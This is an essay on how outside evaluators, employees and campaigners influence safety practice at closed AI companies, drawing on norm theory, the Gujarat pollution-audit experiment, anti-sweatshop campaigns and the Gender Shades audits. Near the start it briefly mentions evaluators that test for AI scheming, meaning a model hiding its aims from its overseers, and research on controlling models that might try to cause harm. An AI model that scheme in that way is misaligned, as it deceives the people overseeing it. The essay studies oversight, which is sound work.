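# How outside auditors and internal advocates affect safety practice at closed AI companies

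## How outsiders and staff can press a company that controls its own disclosure

A closed AI company keeps its models, training data and internal records private and decides what outsiders may see. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build many of the most capable AI systems, all work this way. They also make most of the decisions about safety, such as which dangers to test for before a release, what result would justify a delay, and how much to tell the public. Laws in California and the European Union now require the largest developers to disclose some safety information, but neither gives independent researchers a general right to inspect the companies. So employees and outsiders who want one of these companies to act more carefully have to persuade its leaders or find someone with power over them.

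Political scientists and sociologists have studied similar problems for decades, mostly in cases where people pressed governments over torture, voting rights or weapons. They have tried to explain how people with little formal power sometimes change what powerful institutions do, and why promised changes so often fail to happen.

### What the company controls

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, on machines that the company owns or rents. Outsiders normally reach it through a chat product or a paid programming interface, with filters that the company can change at any time. Researchers can find plenty of faults this way, but they need permission to learn how the model behaves with the filters off, what it writes in the reasoning that the company hides from users, or whether a newer version used only inside the company behaves worse.

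Permission to test usually comes with a contract. The company can set how many days the testing lasts, which version the testers get and which internal documents they read. It can also ask to see the report before publication and redact passages. Some redactions are justified, such as those that remove instructions for making a weapon or details of a flaw in the company's security. Outside readers cannot easily tell these from redactions that only spare the company embarrassment.

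Staff see far more than outsiders do. They know whether the company ran the tests it promised and who overruled whom, which testing the model cannot reveal. But they have signed confidentiality agreements, may receive much of their pay as equity, and work in a small industry where a reputation for leaking spreads quickly.

### Who does the pressing

Some of the pressure comes from external evaluators, which test a company's models or review its safety claims, usually by agreement with the company. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research, which began in London, tests for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge of it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body created in 2023, tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking and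 tries to break their safeguards. It relies largely on companies' voluntary cooperation. Redwood Research, also in Berkeley, is more of a research group. It develops ways to limit the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm, and has run experiments jointly with Anthropic.

People often call AI evaluators auditors, but most of them do less than an auditor does. An auditor checks an organisation's conduct or claims against a stated standard. A financial auditor has accounting rules to apply, a legal right in many countries to see the books, and a duty to give an opinion that shareholders will read. An AI evaluator may have none of these. If an evaluator finds that a model cannot yet carry out a long cyberattack, that finding covers only the version tested, on the days of the test. It does not establish whether the company followed its safety policy, the published commitment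 to test for dangerous capabilities and apply matching safeguards. Someone would have to compare the company's records with the policy to establish that, and few AI evaluators yet do this in full.

Internal advocates are employees who press the company to adopt or keep a safety practice. Many, but not all, work on safety teams. Former employees can often speak more freely, but the field moves so fast that their knowledge is out of date within months. Reporters can publish without anyone's permission, but they need sources and can seldom check a technical claim without help. These groups need one another because the people who know most are generally the least free to talk.

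### Leaving, speaking up and going outside

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy members of an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). A credible threat of exit strengthens voice, because managers who fear losing someone have a reason to listen. Actual exit can weaken voice. Hirschman argued that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and the organisation loses the complaints that might have led it to improve. This matters a good deal for safety teams, which are small enough that a few resignations can remove a company's most persistent critics.

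Hirschman also saw that some people who leave an organization still live with its effects. Parents who move a child out of a failing public school still live among the people it educates. Similarly, a researcher who quits an AI company still lives in the world where it releases its models, and so has a reason to keep complaining from outside. The company has a reason to prevent this. Until 2024, for example, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees' vested equity at risk unless they promised not to disparage the company.

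*Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), by the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, describes what happens when people whose complaints fail at home look for help elsewhere. In one of its cases, Argentina under military rule in the 1970s, families of people abducted by the regime could get nothing from their own government. They passed testimony to human rights groups abroad, which got foreign governments to press the generals. Keck and Sikkink called this the boomerang pattern because the complaint leaves the country and returns with more force.

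*Activists Beyond Borders*, by Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, sorts the tactics of advocacy networks into four kinds of politics. In information politics, advocates get credible facts quickly to the people who can use them. In symbolic politics, they find an event or story that makes a remote problem vivid. In leverage politics, they bring in someone stronger, who has money, votes or standing that the target wants. Campaigners against sweatshops did this when they turned Nike's customers against conditions in its suppliers' factories. In accountability politics, advocates hold the target to something it has already promised. Accountability politics suits AI well because the leading companies have published safety policies, so a critic can compare a release with the policy without first having to win an argument about what safety requires.

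For an AI company, the border that matters is the confidentiality agreement. Suppose an engineer learns that managers mean to release a model before staff have finished a promised test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The boomerang would then run like this:

1. The engineer objects to a manager, then to a senior executive, and gets nowhere. Without this blockage there would be little reason to take the risks that follow.
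2. The engineer takes the information to someone outside, perhaps a researcher who understands the test or a reporter who can protect a source.
3. The outside ally checks the story and puts it into a form that others can use, for instance by setting the release date beside the company's own safety policy.
4. People who have something the company needs take it up. Business customers can ask for assurances before they renew a contract. Researchers with several job offers can choose a rival. Legislators can hold hearings or write laws, and courts can order the company to produce documents.
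5. The company's leaders weigh that pressure against the cost of waiting. They finish the test, or offer something smaller, or deny the story.

Pressure on the company can fail at any step. An engineer may keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit, and customers may care but have no safer supplier.

It is also unclear how pressure works when it succeeds. *The path of the boomerang*, an article in *International Studies Quarterly*, separates a direct effect, in which exposure itself changes the violator's behavior, from an indirect one, in which exposure leads third parties to press the violator. If a chief executive dislikes bad publicity enough to act on it, advocates only need to publish. Otherwise, they have to work out beforehand which customer or legislative committee will care.

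External evaluators are less independent than the foreign allies of the Argentine families, who did not depend on the generals. An evaluator that tests unreleased models relies for access on the company it might need to criticise, and can lose that access by going public. It knows more than an ordinary outsider because of this access, but is less free to use what it knows.

Outsiders can also start a campaign and then seek insiders' support. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes campaigns that international organisations start after being blocked themselves and then carry out through local partners. The AI counterpart would be an evaluator who fails to get access and looks for employees to back the demand. Outsiders who start a campaign this way have to show that they represent insiders, because they can't say that insiders asked for help, as the organisers of Keck and Sikkink's campaigns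 could.

### From concession to compliance, or to a policy on paper

A target's first response to pressure is seldom its final one. In *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink studied governments accused of abuses and described a typical sequence, the spiral model. A government represses its opponents. When outsiders find out, it denies that they have any right to judge it. As the pressure grows, it makes tactical concessions, such as freeing a few prisoners, to quiet its critics. Later it accepts the norm in principle, signs treaties and writes the rule into law, a phase known in the model as prescriptive status. Finally, its behaviour comes to mostly match the rule. A government can stall at any stage.

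Concessions can commit the people who make them to more than they expect. A ruler who frees prisoners to please foreign donors has begun to talk as though the norm applied, and critics can quote those statements later. For an AI company, denial might be a statement that outsiders do not understand its systems well enough to judge them. A tactical concession might be giving a friendly tester a few days' access before one release. Prescriptive status would be a published policy promising outside testing for every release, and consistent behaviour would be holding back a release because the testers have not finished.

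*Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, gives a reason to distrust the published policy. It argues that organisations adopt many formal rules because the rules make them look proper to funders, regulators and the public, whether or not the rules help the work. When a rule gets in the way of the work, the organisation can keep the rule on paper and carry on as before, which is known as decoupling. This can happen without anyone lying, and the staff who wrote the policy may believe every word. Meyer and Rowan added that such organisations tend to avoid close inspection, since an inspector would find the gap between policy and practice. On their account, a request to read the company's internal records threatens a decoupled policy much more than a request to test its model.

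### How a practice spreads from one company to others

If advocates change one company, its rivals may not follow. The best-known account of how standards spread is Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), which defines a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity" and describes a three-stage life cycle for norms.

The cycle begins with emergence, when norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others to adopt a new standard. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, left the battle of Solferino in 1859 determined to protect the wounded and those who treat them, and he helped to found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders who regarded captured medical staff as spoils of war. If enough states adopt the norm, a cascade follows, in which more states adopt it because others already have. Governments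 want to look legitimate and to belong, and their leaders want to think well of themselves, so praise and censure from earlier adopters begin to influence them. The last stage is internalisation, when people follow the norm out of habit and no longer argue about it. Much of this habit comes from professional training, as when medical schools teach doctors to put life first.

Women's suffrage shows how sharply the pace of adoption can change. After the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty countries to give women the vote, and none did so without strong pressure from a domestic movement. About forty-eight more countries followed in the next twenty years, and by then governments were acting even where no domestic movement pressed them.

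Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely tips before about a third of states have adopted it, though they concede that no theory yet explains why tipping happens or predicts where it will. Which states adopt the norm also matters. Sixty states supported a ban on land mines by May 1997. France and Britain, which both produced mines, came to support it in the middle of that year, and by December 124 states had joined the treaty. The norm cascaded even though the United States stayed out.

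This arithmetic doesn't work well for AI. If five or six companies build the most capable models, a third of them is two. Each of those companies is also "critical" in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, because a single holdout with a leading model could defeat the purpose of the norm. An apparent cascade among AI companies may consist of only two or three boardroom decisions, and two or three more could undo it.

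Clear, specific norms also spread more easily than vague ones. Keck and Sikkink find that norms against bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people spread well too, especially when a short chain of causes links the act to the injury. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that this may be why norms against smoking gained force once people learned what second-hand smoke does to bystanders. AI safety advocates often lack this advantage because much of what they want to prevent has not happened, and specialists disagree about how it would. They can still tie a new demand to an old norm. Opponents of chemical weapons, for example, benefited from an existing prohibition on poison. Calling outside testing an "audit" is a similar attempt, which helps explain why the word has become common before the practice has.

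An organisation that promotes a norm will also shape it. Many World Bank economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify the costs and benefits. AI evaluators may have a similar bias. Because their skill is in testing models, they are likely to ask for better tests and may ask less often for things they cannot measure, such as a safety team's right to stop a release.

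### Companies are not states

Nearly all of this theory developed around governments, and Finnemore and Sikkink say that their subject is norms for the behaviour of states. Companies differ from states in serious ways. Whereas a state that stops torturing prisoners does not lose territory to a neighbour that carries on, a company that spends two more months on testing may lose customers to a competitor that does not. Its leaders can argue, sometimes sincerely, that the less careful company would then set the pace for everyone.

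Unlike a government hiding a torture chamber, an AI company also has legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting its weights from thieves and its methods from competitors. Its refusal to open its records is therefore weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a refusal would be in a human rights case. Human rights campaigners could also cite treaties, while AI advocates can often cite only the company's own policy, which the company can rewrite.

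Competition gives advocates some ways to apply pressure that the opponents of a dictatorship never had. Customers can switch supplier and sought-after researchers can switch employer quickly and without leaving the country. The theory also covers companies to some extent. Keck and Sikkink counted Nestlé, the target of a long boycott over infant formula, among the bodies that advocacy networks try to influence. Finnemore and Sikkink hold that norm entrepreneurs usually need governments to endorse their cause, but they note an exception that the political scientist Paul Wapner found in environmental politics. Activists there pressed polluters directly, as in the campaign against McDonald's clamshell sandwich containers.

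Risse, Ropp and Sikkink later extended their theory in *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013) to cover corporations, guerrilla groups, and both democratic and authoritarian great powers. One chapter examines whether members of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme that relies on firms' reputations and cannot coerce them, behave any better or merely use the UN's logo. The book also treats a target's vulnerability, both material and social, as important. By the same reasoning, an AI company that is struggling to hire, or that has built its brand on safety, is easier for critics to pressure than one with neither vulnerability.

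The theory is most useful here for identifying who might press whom, and by what means. It gives much less reason to expect a company to move from denial to compliance, because the evidence for that sequence comes from governments. A company with strong rivals might well stop after making concessions.

### Telling influence from coincidence

Companies change their practices for many reasons, and advocates have an incentive to take credit. Four questions help to assess the advocates' influence. Did the company's practice change? Had outsiders or staff asked for that change? Could a law, an incident or commercial interest explain it? Did it last?

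Practice means what people at the company do, such as the tests they run, the releases they delay and the records they let outsiders read. Keck and Sikkink recognised lesser kinds of influence, such as getting an issue onto the agenda or changing how the target talks about it. These are worth recording, but they fall well short of changing conduct. Finnemore and Sikkink illustrate the difference with the United States, which went on using land mines in Korea but felt it had to explain why. The explanation is evidence that it recognised a norm against them. Similarly, an AI company that publishes its reasons for skipping an outside test shows that it knows others expect one, even though it doesn't run the test.

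The number of reported problems is a poor measure of whether practice has improved or worsened. In *Transnational Advocacy Networks* (Dejusticia, 2018), Sikkink describes an "information paradox" in which advocates who are good at exposing a problem can make their own efforts look ineffective. An AI company that lets outside evaluators in should expect more published faults than one that keeps them out, even though it may be safer.

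A letter or published recommendation that predates the company's decision is strong evidence that outsiders or staff asked for the change, far stronger than a later claim of credit. The request must also closely match what the company did. If evaluators asked to read internal records and the company instead gave them an extra week with the model, they won a concession, but the company may have offered it to avoid the original request.

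The hardest part of crediting advocates with a change is ruling out other explanations. A new law may have required the step, or an embarrassing failure may have left no alternative. One check is to look at competitors that faced the same law and the same market but no campaign. Scholars of women's suffrage could compare dozens of countries, but there are only a handful of AI companies, so any such comparison will be weak. Advocates may also have had influence even if the company acted for commercial reasons. Finnemore and Sikkink object to treating norms and rational self-interest as opposites, since norm entrepreneurs often succeed by changing how people understand their interests. If good candidates turn down jobs because of a report on a company's safety record, and the company fixes the problem in order to hire them, the report had an effect. The test is whether the company would have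 made the same change at about the same time if the advocates had kept quiet, and often the best available answer will be a rough probability.

Quiet months are a weak test of whether a change will last. Better tests are the next release against a strong rival and the departure of the executive who agreed to the change. Even norms that almost everyone has endorsed can decay. In the 2000s, aid donors signed up to common principles for making aid more effective, but they changed rather little in practice and the norm faded. A practice is easier to drop if it depends on one chief executive's goodwill than if it is backed by a contract, a statute or a profession's habits.

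## Factory audits and anti-sweatshop campaigns

Factories are much easier to study than AI companies because there are thousands of them. Economists can measure what auditors and campaigners achieved by comparing factories that came under pressure with similar ones that did not. The best evidence on auditors comes from an experiment on pollution in India, and the best evidence on campaigners comes from the Indonesian factories that supplied Nike and its rivals.

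### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required outside audits of its more polluting plants since 1996, when the state's High Court decided that ordinary inspections were failing. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the waste water and the gas from the boiler chimney, and sends a yearly report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The court's safeguards require audit teams to have technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years, bar firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and allow the regulator to decertify auditors who file false reports.

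By 2009 nobody involved had much faith in the system. Auditors and plants both told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. That was far less than the cost of taking samples and analysing them in a laboratory, so some auditors were presumably not taking them. The regulator gave the reports only a cursory review because it thought they were useless. Industry had gone to court to have the audits abolished, complaining that the regulator never followed up on them.

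Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and most were textile factories. They put about half the plants, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
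- The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

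Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old rules. This gave the researchers two readings from the same chimney or drain, taken at nearly the same time, one of them by a college that the plant was not paying.

Under the old rules, auditors reported much less pollution than the back-checks found. The legal limit for suspended particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met it, with 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings were false passes.

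The new rules cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Some misreporting continued. Auditors still put 39% of particle readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Better auditors cannot explain the improvement, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once in the second year, and these same firms reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them.

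About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The fall was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the way the regulator punished offenders, which gave a plant slightly over the limit little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator issued closure notices or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

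The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the estimated fall, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings were genuine, since those plants had bad records and failed on other pollutants too.

Plants were randomly assigned to the new rules, so a change in the law or the market can't easily explain the difference between the groups. The pollution comparison excluded plants that were also in a separate experiment with extra inspections. Economists and a regulator with legal power over both the plants and the auditors pushed for the change, without a public campaign.

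The regulator later adopted much of the reform. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the board's leadership approved random allocation of auditors, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012, and put them into effect in January 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, from the economists' own research network, describes the changes as part of what the experiment tested. The bonus for accuracy does not appear in either account. Auditors may not have stayed as honest as they were in the experiment, which lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warned that the benefits could fade if, for example, the people rechecking audits began to collude with the auditors.

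### Bias without bribery

Many of Gujarat's auditors were evidently making numbers up. But even if every auditor were honest, reports would still favour clients as long as clients chose their auditors. Auditors differ in small ways, such as whether they repeat a suspiciously high measurement or accept it. Suppose 100 plants are split evenly between strict and lenient auditors, and the strict ones fail 20 of their 50. If those 20 plants hire lenient auditors the following year, the lenient auditors will have 70 of the 100 jobs. Fewer plants will fail, even though no plant has become cleaner and no auditor has changed methods.

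Auditors can also see who gets rehired. As Duflo and colleagues point out, a reputation for leniency brings in work from other plants as well as repeat business. Price makes this worse, because the cheapest auditor has an advantage when the client wants a pass and doesn't care how the auditor reached it, and the easiest way to charge less is to take fewer samples.

Auditors may also be biased for psychological reasons. Duflo and colleagues cite Max Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can overcome much of this bias, at least where auditors report a number that somebody else can check.

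It is harder to tell which part of the reform caused its effects. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, better-paid auditors could keep the money and go on inventing readings. Auditors who were back-checked but not randomly assigned would still have a reason to please the next client. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the samples. There is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, because the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But the bonus scheme started at the same time for every auditor under the new rules, so this is weaker evidence than the main result.

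Auditors who check clothing and electronics factories against a buyer's code of conduct show a similar pattern on a far larger scale. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had visited the supplier before, or when the team was less experienced, less trained or all male.

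Because these auditors weren't assigned at random, the comparison can't prove that payment or familiarity caused the difference. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may be better run, for instance. But the result for payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, and the result for training raises a separate concern, that even an entirely independent auditor can miss things. A buyer that pays for audits isn't neutral either, since a brand that has just told its customers that its suppliers treat workers well may not want to hear otherwise.

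### Campaigns against sweatshops in Indonesia

Anti-sweatshop campaigners wanted higher pay and better conditions for factory workers, but they had no legal power over the factories. In the 1990s they put pressure on the Western brands that bought from the factories. One of their main targets was Indonesia, where dozens of subcontractors worked for Nike, Reebok and Adidas.

Wages in Indonesia rose, but the government was also raising the minimum wage, partly under pressure from the United States. Mahmood and Powell (2024) write in *No Sweat?* that the legal minimum doubled in real terms between 1988 and 1996, partly because of activism. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore credit the campaigns with some of the law's effect.

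Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, could separate the campaigns' effect on wages from that of the minimum wage because the minimum wage applied everywhere and the campaigns did not. They compared wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the regions or industries that activists had targeted with wage growth elsewhere, before and after the campaigns began. If wages in the two groups would otherwise have risen at the same rate, the extra growth at the targeted firms is the effect of the campaigns.

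Harrison and Scorse found a large effect on real wages. An earlier version of their study, *Improving the conditions of workers?* (2005), put the extra rise at about 20%. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004) had estimated that the law and the campaigns together raised real wages for unskilled workers at targeted plants by 50%. So the campaigns raised wages, but the law probably raised them more.

The gains hurt the targeted firms, which invested less and made smaller profits, and their smaller plants were more likely to close. Harrison and Scorse found no significant effect on total employment from the campaigns, and in the 2004 version they explained that surviving plants hired enough workers to make up for the closures. Doubling the minimum wage, by contrast, cut employment by 12% to 36%, depending on the method, according to Mahmood and Powell's summary of the 2010 article.

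The finding on jobs is now in dispute. Makioka (2021), in *The impact of anti‐sweatshop activism on employment*, argued that the targeted firms had differed from the comparison firms from the start. Makioka instead used synthetic control, which weights untargeted firms so that their past employment matches that of the targeted firms. Mahmood and Powell report that Makioka estimated a 29.8% fall in employment at targeted firms. Mahmood and Powell are critics of the movement who work at a free-market institute, but Makioka's objection is serious. If the two groups of firms were poorly matched, the wage estimate could have been distorted too.

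A later case also suggests that these campaigns can put jobs at risk. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, Western brands signed two agreements on fire and building safety. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* (Grier et al., 2023) estimates that the reaction to the disaster left Bangladesh with 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer garment jobs by 2017. These figures include the effect of any buyers leaving Bangladesh, so they overstate the campaigners' effect if those buyers would have left anyway.

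In Indonesia, wages rose, as activists had asked, and by more than the law alone can explain. Makioka thinks the campaigns worked partly by making firms obey the minimum wage, which many employers in poor countries ignore. It is less clear whether the gains lasted, because Harrison and Scorse's data stop in 1996. Kumar and Mahoney report in *Stitching Together* that real wages for garment workers fell in most producing countries between 2001 and 2011. This is weak evidence about the Indonesian plants, but it means the campaigns did not start a general rise in garment pay.

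### The limits of monitoring at Nike

Brands also responded to the campaigns by writing codes of conduct for their suppliers and sending people to check compliance. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) examines whether working conditions improved, using audits of more than 800 Nike suppliers in 51 countries from 1998 to 2005.

Nike had put considerable money and staff into the effort, but Locke and colleagues concluded that monitoring alone produced only limited results. Conditions improved much more where suppliers also got help scheduling work and improving quality and efficiency, probably because many violations start with the way a factory is run. A supplier that plans badly falls behind on its orders and makes its workers stay late to catch up. An inspector can record the illegal overtime every year, but that doesn't fix the planning.

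This evidence is also weaker than evidence from an experiment, since the suppliers that got help may have been the ones most willing to change. But other researchers have reached similar conclusions about monitoring. Distelhorst and Locke's *Does Compliance Pay* describes early hopes that consumers and activists could raise standards without the state, followed by repeated findings of serious violations in privately monitored factories. Nike seems to have made a real effort to check its suppliers, so its case was not quite decoupling, but the checks left much of the work unchanged.

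### From factories to AI companies

The bias that comes from companies choosing their own auditors carries over most directly to AI. AI companies usually choose their external evaluators, and even an unpaid evaluator can lose access. A company can end up with a lenient evaluator without meaning to, by inviting back the one that was easiest to work with.

Gujarat's remedy would be harder to copy in full. The experiment could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year, but few organisations can test an advanced AI model for hacking ability or scheming, and each needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors first have to learn about the client, as in financial audits. Setting up a common fund and having a second evaluator repeat some of the tests would require fewer organisations. But a regulator imposed the new rules in Gujarat, and AI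 companies would have to accept them voluntarily or be required to by law.

Repeating the tests would also prove less at an AI company than at a factory. Two people with the same equipment can sample the same drain ten days apart and expect similar numbers, and the law sets a limit. AI safety has no standard unit of measurement and no agreed score above which a model is too dangerous to release. Two competent teams can test whether a model helps with biological weapons and disagree because one wrote better prompts or gave the model more time. A worse result from the second team would therefore not show that the first had been dishonest or careless.

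It would be easier to check a company's records. A company either ran the tests listed in its safety policy before a release or it didn't, and it tested either the version it released or an earlier one. Someone with access to the records could check a random sample of the company's claims about its testing, much as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings. That would catch a false claim, but it would not show whether the tests were any good.

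Better information also makes little difference unless someone acts on it. In Gujarat, the plants that reduced their pollution were the ones at risk of losing their electricity. An honest report on an AI model will probably change little if the company loses nothing by ignoring it.

Anti-sweatshop campaigners put pressure on factories through the brands they supplied. Shoppers could picture the person who had made a pair of Nikes, and they could refuse to buy them. An AI company's customers can leave too, but they can't see whether it skipped a safety test. The Indonesian campaigners also demanded pay that could be checked on a payslip, and in part they were asking firms to obey existing law. An AI campaign comes closest to this when it asks a company to keep a specific promise by a specific date.

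Nike's experience suggests that evaluators should also ask why a company breaks its promises. If managers fix a release date before the safety team knows how long its tests will take, an external evaluator may report rushed testing at every release. To fix this, the company would have to change the schedule or hire more testers. An evaluator can recommend either change but can't order it.

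## Audits and scorecards made without the companies' consent

Gujarat's auditors had to enter a plant to sample its chimney. Software is easier to inspect because anyone who can buy it can test it without asking the company. Anyone can also grade a company's published policies. The company can't punish these critics by withdrawing access, and it can't redact their reports. But they never see the company's records and have to rely on publicity to get anything changed.

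Publicity may work best when outsiders can measure the fault themselves, and less well when they need the company's data. A 2018 audit of face-analysis software and two later scorecards of AI companies give some evidence on this.

### Testing software that anyone could use

In 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, offered software that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. None had published accuracy figures on the standard tests. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested whether the software worked equally well on everyone. Joy Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab. Timnit Gebru, whom Google later dismissed, was then at Microsoft Research, so she worked for one of the companies being tested.

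The existing sets of test photographs were little help. In IJB-A, a set released by a US government agency, nearly 80% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. A product could have failed on all of those women and still got more than 95% of the faces right.

Buolamwini and Gebru made a new set of faces from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa for darker skin and Iceland, Finland and Sweden for lighter skin, because all six had many women in parliament. A dermatologist gave each face one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. They counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so an error of one type usually wouldn't move a face to the other group. They worked out each person's sex from names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because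 the software did.

They then ran the portraits through the three products and calculated an error rate, the share of faces whose sex the software got wrong, for each combination of sex and skin type. The products classified 88% to 94% of all faces correctly, but they misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the portraits but more than 60% of each product's errors.

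The gap remained when Buolamwini and Gebru looked only at the South African portraits, which were about as sharp as the European ones and showed people with a wide range of skin types. They checked these separately because the African portraits as a whole tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, which might have explained the gap. Every South African portrait that Microsoft's software got wrong was of a darker-skinned woman.

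Researchers call this kind of test an audit, although no law or industry standard set a minimum accuracy for the software. The testers used the products much as an ordinary software developer would, which reduced the risk of breaking the companies' terms of service.

### What the named companies changed

Security researchers often warn a software maker privately before they publish a flaw, and the face-analysis audit did much the same. On 19 December 2017, the three companies received a version of the paper with the company names removed. The names became public in February 2018, when the *New York Times* covered the study. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

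*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. It also tested Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company, neither of which the first audit had named. The table gives error rates on the same set of portraits.

| Company | Named in first audit | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
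| Microsoft | Yes | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, the group identified in the first audit as most in need of improvement. This is partly because the 0.3% error rate for lighter-skinned men could hardly fall at all. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, which is better evidence that it influenced them.

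In 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, had results for darker-skinned women similar to those of the named companies a year earlier. This is rough evidence that the named companies' improvement was not just part of an industry-wide trend that would have happened without the audit.

This comparison is much weaker than the one in Gujarat. Nobody had run the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved a lot from a worse starting point. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose them at random. They picked Amazon after learning that police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos had already felt some of the pressure, which would make the audit's effect look smaller than it was. IBM, on the other hand, moved so fast that it may have been working on an update before the warning arrived, which would make the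 effect look larger. The audit probably sped up the repairs, but two companies are too few to tell by how much.

The companies may also have tuned their software to the test. Nobody had given them the portraits, but the 2018 paper contained enough detail for them to assemble the same set. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. Both figures can be correct, but a reader who saw only IBM's would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

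IBM's effort to make its software more accurate on a wider range of faces also did some harm, because the company built a face-recognition dataset from Flickr photos of people who had not agreed to be included.

### Amazon's objection and the sale of software to police

Amazon rejected the study's result. In *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood (2019), who ran AI at Amazon's cloud business, called the study misleading. He pointed out that it tested facial analysis, which estimates attributes such as a person's sex. Police mainly want facial recognition, which looks for a match between two photographs, and a poor score on facial analysis doesn't prove a poor score on facial recognition. Wood added that Amazon had updated Rekognition since the test, and that it advised police to use a confidence threshold of 99%.

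Wood was right that the tasks differ, but the advice about confidence was not binding. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported that a sheriff's office using Amazon's software had told a journalist that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold. Buolamwini replied to Wood that even accurate face recognition could be abused. Later in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that some false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for African-American and Asian faces than for white ones. This industry-wide finding doesn't settle how well Amazon's product matched faces, but it does make the first audit look like a reasonable warning about recognition as well.

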